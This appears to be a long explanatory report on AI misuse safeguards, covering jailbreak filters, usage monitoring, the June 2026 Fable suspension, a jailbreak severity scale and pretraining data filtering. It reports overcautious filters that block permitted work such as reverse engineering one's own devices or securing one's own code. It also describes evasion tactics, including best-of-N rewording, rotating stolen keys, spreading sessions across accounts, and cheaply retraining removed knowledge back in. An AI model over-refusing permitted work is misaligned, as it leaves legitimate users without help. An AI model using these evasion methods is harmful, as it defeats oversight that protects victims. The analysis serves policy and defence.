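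A filter with a low failure rate can still fail when someone tries repeatedly. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. If a filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, retries probably help less, because a classifier tends to give similar requests similar scores. Anthropic also expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need.

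A serious attack usually requires several answers from the model. If an attacker needed ten answers that the filter normally blocks, and each took 100 attempts on average, they would have to make about 1,000 attempts, which would give the provider many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same technique works at every step, so discovering one matters much more than discovering a narrow jailbreak.

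Some observers thought any successful bypass discredited the filters. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that users had got past Fable's restriction on cyberattacks within days of its release. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor. Both statements can be true if the users reached only the safety margin, but most outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of where that margin ends. One exception is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers tested the filters before and after the June update. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the filters were extremely strong.

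For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its own tests, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and had the security company Gray Swan carry out automated attacks. It found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, and says the same of Fable 5 and Opus 5. This differs from finding no universal jailbreak, because Anthropic's draft severity scale also counts how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A broad jailbreak that only a few experts know might therefore rank below critical.

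Results from different companies are even harder to compare. Anthropic pointed out in June that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. If one developer reports only universal jailbreaks and another reports every forbidden answer, the second could look worse even if its filter is better. Testing time matters too, because a filter that nobody has attacked for long will have few known failures. Reactor operators avoid this problem because they all measure leakage as a percentage of the containment's air per day.

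### The cost in legitimate work

Fewer than 5% of Fable 5's early sessions involved a fallback, Anthropic's term for a switch to a weaker model. A session can contain many requests, so the share of blocked requests was probably much smaller. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of requests were blocked. The 5% also includes sessions in which the filter was right to block a request, so it is not a false-positive rate.

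Individual users can differ widely from an average like this. An accountant may never see a fallback, while a biologist may see one in nearly every session. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Understanding AI described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

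In August a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most of the improvement was for everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and for clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber filters, updated in September, produce 60% fewer false positives than before. In the same announcement, it says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which is a different measure because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop came from allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities, so the figure does not show how much came from better recognition and how much from looser rules. The 5.1 filters are still more likely to intervene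 than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

False positives also affect work outside security and biology. Some tasks on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, triggered Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic scored those tasks as zero.

Complaints grew in the autumn, particularly from people who reverse engineer their own devices, taking them apart to learn how they work. Many of them used Reverse Engineer Anything, a free add-on for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to examine the software in a smart television or how a 3D printer communicates. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, collected reports that the AI tools had begun to resist such requests.

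VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that Claude Code users ran into safety checks when they asked it to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code), and that OpenAI, citing "cyber abuse", sent warnings to some people using Codex and closed the accounts of others. Those affected included a person who was examining Samsung televisions. The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* notes that users also reported Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering.

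Neither company officially forbids reverse engineering, and Anthropic's list counts reverse engineering malware as benign. It is probably restricted anyway because the early steps look the same whatever the purpose. Someone who wants to know what data a television sends to its manufacturer has to decompile its software first, and so does someone looking for a way to break in. Fable's permission to look for flaws does not extend to compiled programs, so a hobbyist can end up in the safety margin just because the manufacturer didn't publish the code.

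How a company responds to a false positive matters as much as how often false positives happen. A user who is switched to Opus 4.8 gets somewhat worse answers for the rest of the session. A user who is banned loses the account and perhaps the work stored in it, so a company that bans users needs a much lower rate of mistakes than one that redirects requests.

Another complaint came from a developer who wanted to secure his own product. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), he describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the filters stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up special terms on data retention. He finished the analysis with an open-weight model instead, according to *Claudes Cyber-Schutz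 bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Cornelißen cautions that this is one person's experience and that the post does not name the Claude model involved, but the post received more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns or operates. Under the policy, a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. The filter is stricter than the policy because it cannot check who owns the code.

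When a filter turns away people trying to secure their own software, some flaws stay open for attackers to use. A wider safety margin on the filter can therefore increase the harm from cyberattacks as well as reduce it, and the best width depends on which effect is larger. Reactor siting doesn't involve this tradeoff, because an empty field around a plant may waste good land but does not make an accident worse.

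### The pause on new releases

In late November Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and it paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve them. Its chief executive announced the pause in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause. The pause has no fixed end date and is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to the training of Anthropic's next model.

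A stronger model needs a better filter, as the earlier example helps show. Suppose a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as damaging. To keep the expected harm the same, the filter has to miss a tenth as many dangerous requests. At a threshold of 0.5 it missed ten, so now it can miss only one. Even at a threshold of 0.2 it missed two, while blocking 5,000 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold further might meet the target, but it would make the model useless to many of its intended users. The developer then has to train a better classifier or hold the model back.

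In June, Anthropic instead released Fable 5 with very broad filters and narrowed them afterwards. The pause suggests that Anthropic no longer considers a wide safety margin sufficient for the next step in ability. Because the pause costs Anthropic revenue, it makes Amodei's criticism of the company's own filters more credible than a favourable test result would. Models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, remain available during the pause. According to Cornelißen, Fable 5.2 still redirects requests for penetration testing and exploit writing.

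An applicant whose reactor fails the siting test faces a similar choice between better barriers and a different site. But the regulator sets and publishes the dose limit, and anyone with the inputs can repeat the calculation, whereas Anthropic sets the standard for its own classifiers and decides when they meet it. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could give a federal centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would need a way to measure whether a filter is good enough, and so far the main evidence is how long testers have tried and failed to break it.

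## Usage monitoring and cutting off access

A request filter has to decide within moments, usually from a single conversation. A provider that stores its traffic can review it later, compare weeks of requests across many accounts, and cut off the people it finds attacking others. Because this happens after the model has answered, the benefit depends on how much of the harm is still to come when the provider notices.

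### From stored traffic to a ban

To monitor usage, the provider stores prompts and answers for a set period, and automated systems search them for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which a user rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Hundreds of rewordings in a row are easy to recognise, even though any one of them might pass for a clumsy question. Espionage and extortion campaigns also tend to become visible only across many requests, so monitors miss such harmful work when they cannot link the requests.

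People then check some of what the systems flag. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations with its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

The response depends on what the reviewers find. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, the company temporarily makes its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, then relaxes them after a period with few or no violations. Providers also send warnings, as OpenAI did to some Codex users who were reverse engineering their own devices. In serious cases they ban the accounts, train their detection systems on what they have learned, and pass information to the authorities, other companies and sometimes the victims.

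Some investigations begin with a tip from outside. OpenAI found a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network had used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams and to impersonate the police. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company. In such cases, the provider's own monitoring had apparently not flagged the activity, or not prominently enough for anyone to act on it.

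A banned user may return, often with a replacement account from a reseller. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes renewed activity by a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that OpenAI had dealt with before. The operation was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one AI model. Each provider can search only its own traffic, so it may see one harmless-looking stage of a project whose other stages run elsewhere.

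### The 30-day rule

Many companies used to buy AI services on terms of zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. This protects trade secrets and client files but leaves the provider no records to search later. On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos under the rule. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The company deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep a conversation longer.

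Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, because many of them work under rules that bar an AI company's reviewers from seeing privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a variant, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send flags to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

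The variant went into public beta in November. Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers and can be fed into the customer's other security software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself and the data never leaves its systems. The monitoring also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into a database. During the rollout, Anthropic lets some eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, so for that traffic it has the real-time filters but not the month of records it could otherwise search.

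In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It differs in who learns of a problem, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, without the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who disagrees can appeal and may choose to share the relevant content.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank's security team knows which employees should be testing its network at three in the morning, and it can recognise a stolen key or a misbehaving agent faster than an outsider could. But if an attacker's front company qualified for the scheme, it would receive the alerts about itself. This is probably rare, because Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations. A more common problem may be that third-party victims are not warned.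 When Anthropic's own investigators can read an attacker's conversations, they can find out whom the attacker has broken into and warn them. Under the new arrangement, whether those victims are identified and warned depends on the customer.

### Few attackers among many users

As with request filters, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. A monitor that catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 990 malicious sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

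| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

The monitor flags 990 malicious sessions and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct (990 ÷ 100,989). A provider that banned every flagged user would ban roughly 100 innocent people for each attacker. If reviewers instead spent five minutes checking each flag, they would need about 8,400 hours. A service that handles 100 million sessions a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

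The assumed error rate is also optimistic. Anthropic tested Fable 5 as a monitor at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce a million false alarms here. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) judge a monitor by how much misuse it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, because an operator can stop or investigate only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

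Linking sessions to accounts helps a great deal. Suppose every account has 20 sessions, which gives five million accounts, and the 1,000 malicious sessions belong to 50 of them. The provider investigates only accounts with at least three flagged sessions. Practically all 50 malicious accounts meet this condition. An innocent account has about a one in 900,000 chance of meeting it by accident (1,140 ways to choose three sessions out of 20, times 0.001³), so the provider also investigates about six innocent accounts. Nearly nine in ten of the accounts it investigates are therefore malicious.

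This is the statistical argument for storing data, but an attacker can weaken the monitor by spreading 20 sessions over 20 accounts, so that none of them reaches three flags. Stolen keys have a similar effect because they mix the thief's requests with the owner's. The calculation also assumes that false alarms occur at random, but they cluster. A security researcher may trigger the monitor in every session for good reasons, and would look exactly like one of the 50. People still have to review these accounts, or the provider has to know who its security researchers are, which is another use for a restricted tier.

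### What had happened before the bans

Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have stopped, give some idea of how quickly monitoring works. They usually include how long an attacker operated, which is an upper limit on how long detection took because the developer may watch an account for a while before closing it.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers had Claude inspect networks, write exploit code, collect passwords and sort the stolen data, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. According to Fortune (2025), the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified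 the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. During those ten days, the attackers could presumably keep using accounts that Anthropic had not yet identified.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One concerns a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed AI keys, and rotated the stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets. The stolen data included party donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The activist combined this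 data with older leaks in a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

Fourteen break-ins in a month is about one every two days. If the pace was steady, a provider that stopped the campaign after a week would have limited it to about three victims instead of fourteen. A 30-day storage window would only just have covered the campaign.

Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. In a separate intrusion, the same circle went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes days to detect misuse can end a long campaign, but it is too slow to stop a break-in that takes three hours.

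Monitoring works better against harm that builds up slowly. A propagandist needs months to gain a following, which gives the provider time to act. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency appeared to sell political influence to whoever paid. Most of the articles attracted almost no readers, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built an audience.

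Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. The larger problem is that a threat report contains only what the developer found. Nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of leakage. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos in these cases apart from one case of distillation. That is encouraging, but Fable was on sale for only about nine weeks of the period, partly because of what happened in June.

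### The suspension of June 2026

When a reactor accident gets out of control, operators try to cool the core while the authorities evacuate people nearby. A developer that hosts its model has a simpler option because it can switch the model off. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

It began when Amazon researchers reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Using their prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Senior officials learned of such a bypass through an American company, according to press accounts summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The administration feared that hostile users could do the same. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*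 (Bove, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the administration had also asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The order still allowed American citizens to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

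A developer can withdraw access only as precisely as it can identify its users. A ban on certain countries would have been easier to apply, at least roughly, because a developer can estimate a user's location from a network address, but not their citizenship. Anthropic had begun checking government IDs in April, but only for some new accounts. The order took effect immediately, so to keep its American users online, Anthropic would have needed a passport or equivalent from each of them beforehand.

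Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin and that weaker models could match what Fable had done. It still retrained its classifier to block the technique. The new version also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often, which affected users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

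The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This gave more than 100 American companies and federal agencies access to the model. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use it again from 1 July, after a 19-day interruption.

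At the same time, Anthropic made four commitments. It would give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so they could test both before release. It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research. And it would work with the government and competitors on a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Anthropic also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

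The emergency suspension stopped all outside use of the models through the normal routes within hours, whereas the Japanese authorities were still extending the evacuation around Fukushima weeks after the accident. But it also took Mythos away from the organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in critical software, while attackers who used other models were unaffected. The first organisations to be readmitted lost access for two weeks, and the foreign partners lost it for longer.

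### The dispute over the government's authority

The Commerce Department has long sent "is-informed" letters, private notices telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Many have concerned chips and chip-making equipment for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters are not new, but that the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security adds that it was unclear why Anthropic had been singled out among AI companies, and that some observers suspected a link to an earlier dispute in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

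Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but it does not see how that concern leads to a licence requirement for citizens of every country.

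It is less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. But the department wrote its opinions about ordinary cloud software, years before programs could write exploits on request.

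An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*), arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. Lifting the controls removed the restriction the customer had complained about, so the court may never have to decide the question of authority. Until a court or Congress settles it, a developer cannot be sure that its hosted model won't become a controlled export overnight. The government can shut off a dangerous hosted model in a day if its reading of the law is right. Otherwise, the decision rests with the developer.

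### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had looked at the same bypass and disagreed about how serious it was. Neither could point to an agreed standard. At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

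| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The output is at expert level or speeds up experts considerably |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second attempt |
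| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has produced a dangerous flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's example of the highest level, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and its example of the lowest, CJS-0, is a demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

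The nuclear industry has had such a scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since 1990. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one before, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7. Three Mile Island is at level 5 despite its small release of iodine, because INES ratings also depend on damage to the reactor and its barriers.

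INES mostly rates what has happened. It also covers near misses, in which safety layers fail without exposing anyone, but rates them no higher than level 3. CJS rates what an attacker could do with a technique, so a jailbreak can reach the top level before it has harmed anyone. This makes CJS more useful as an early warning but its ratings harder to verify, because assessors have to estimate how much a prompt would help a hypothetical attacker, whereas inspectors can measure how much iodine a plant has released.

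A CJS level also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match what Fable did for the Amazon researchers, the researchers' bypass had no capability gain and would be CJS-0. The government reacted as though it were near the top of the scale. A shared scale would have shown that Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain, though it could not have settled who was right. The companies now drafting the scale also sell the models it would rate.

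The severity scale is only loosely tied to specific actions. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the reporting channels around the clock. The draft does not set a severity level at which a developer should suspend a model or a government should order the suspension. Emergency plans for reactors set such triggers in advance so that officials do not have to negotiate them during an accident.

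### Answers already given

Switching off a model stops new answers immediately. In this respect it works better than shutting down a reactor, whose fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. At Fukushima, the chain reaction stopped within minutes of the earthquake, but decay heat still melted the cores.

But cutting off access doesn't take back the answers a model has already given. Anyone who used Fable between 9 and 12 June to find flaws in someone's software still had the list of flaws on 13 June. The French-speaking activist's search engine didn't need Claude once it was running, so it stayed online after the stolen keys were disabled. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations kept its working exploits in a private collection, and it still had them after Anthropic banned its accounts. Answers collected for distillation also remain usable as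 training data.

Some of this material becomes less dangerous with time, as radioactive iodine does. An exploit stops working on each computer whose owner installs the patch, and a stolen password is useless after the victim changes it. How quickly this happens depends on the victims, many of whom don't know that they should act, so telling them is often the most useful thing a provider can do after a ban. Anthropic notified organisations hit by the 2025 espionage campaign and worked with the victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. It could do this because it had stored the attackers' conversations or could otherwise reconstruct what they had done.

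By contrast, nobody can recall stolen personal data once it has left the victim's systems, as Pramod and colleagues observe. A bank can replace a payment card in a few days, but a national identity number usually stays the same for life, as does a published record of whom somebody supported in an election.

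## Models trained without dangerous knowledge

The restrictions described so far all fail once somebody copies the weights. A model trained without dangerous knowledge should still be safer, because the copy lacks that knowledge too. The closest reactor measure is a smaller core. A reactor with half the power holds half as much iodine-131, so even if the containment collapses, only half as much can escape.

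This makes removing dangerous knowledge the most promising restriction for open-weight models, provided that nobody can put the knowledge back. Much of the research therefore measures how much retraining it takes to restore it.

### Three ways to limit what a model knows

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Before pretraining, a developer can use a classifier to find dangerous material in the collection and delete it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering of this kind.

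Removing knowledge after pretraining, known as unlearning, is cheaper because the developer can start from a finished model. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, so that it can no longer use what it knows about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that explains why such changes rarely last. Further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and a little more training revives them. Attackers could undo the effects of existing methods within a few hundred training steps.

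A developer can also build a narrow model by training it on material from one field. Protein language models, for example, are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can predict how a mutation would affect a protein. They cannot write a phishing email or break into a computer. But the field itself may be dangerous, since a model that makes accurate predictions about viral proteins could help someone design a more harmful virus. Some developers of biological models therefore filter their training data as well.

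### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is a set of facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but indicate how much a model knows about biological threats.

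Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents passed this check and stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to delete.

The strictest version deleted every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training. When the researchers used the classifier, they deleted 4.96% of the final-stage documents, because it labeled nearly half of the flagged ones harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

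O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions with four answers each. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, they had trained the unfiltered model only until it got about half of the original questions right, so the filter did not have to suppress expert knowledge.

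The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't give them the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This durability is useful because companies often retrain open-weight models for harmless purposes and could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

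Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous material that someone supplied. In an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each prompt included a scientific paper's summary, which contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the model was both retrained and given the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for today's models, which can search for papers themselves, compare dozens of them and explain them to a beginner.

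### Putting the knowledge back

Deleting whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford deleted individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted to preserve.

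Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. They also tested the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

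Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by using some of the deleted documents to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made medical text harder for the model to predict. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model at predicting such articles, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

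Both amounts are tiny compared with the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented hardware, and they treat that run as enough to reverse the safeguard. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. The table compares the amounts of retraining, including those from Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment with protein models.

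| Experiment | Weights in the model | Text used for retraining | Share of original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |

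The rows are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi counted the retraining tokens a model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model can regain the ability to predict text before it regains useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model that was only filtered when retraining ended.

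The comparison with a smaller reactor core fails here because anyone who has the weights and the right documents can add knowledge to a model, while nobody outside the plant can add iodine to a core. In *Deep Ignorance*, the developer trained the model on about 1,800 times as much text as the attacker did.

### Biological models without viral data

Filtering training data has been the main safeguard for open-weight biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed its performance on other proteins.

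Maiwald and colleagues describe an attempt by other researchers to reverse such an exclusion. Those researchers retrained Evo 2 on the missing kind of genome and improved some of its risky abilities. They could not tell how much of the lost ability had come back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving out the viral proteins had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and the largest size, the filtered models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did. For non-viral proteins, the figure was 99%. This suggests that a developer can leave out viral data without making the model much worse at predictions about other proteins.

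Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Restoring the most expensive model, which had 3 billion weights, cost less than $80. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size between the two largest models, and faster between smaller ones. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which a small organisation could afford. The researchers measured predictions about proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

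One finding supports controlling the data. The models needed sequences from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, and leaving out some families had little effect on performance on the others. An attacker who cannot get the sequences would therefore have trouble replacing them with something similar. But most of the relevant sequences are currently in public databases.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

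The Chinese company Moonshot made the most prominent attempt to remove hacking knowledge from an open-weight model. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. The company removed the security data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

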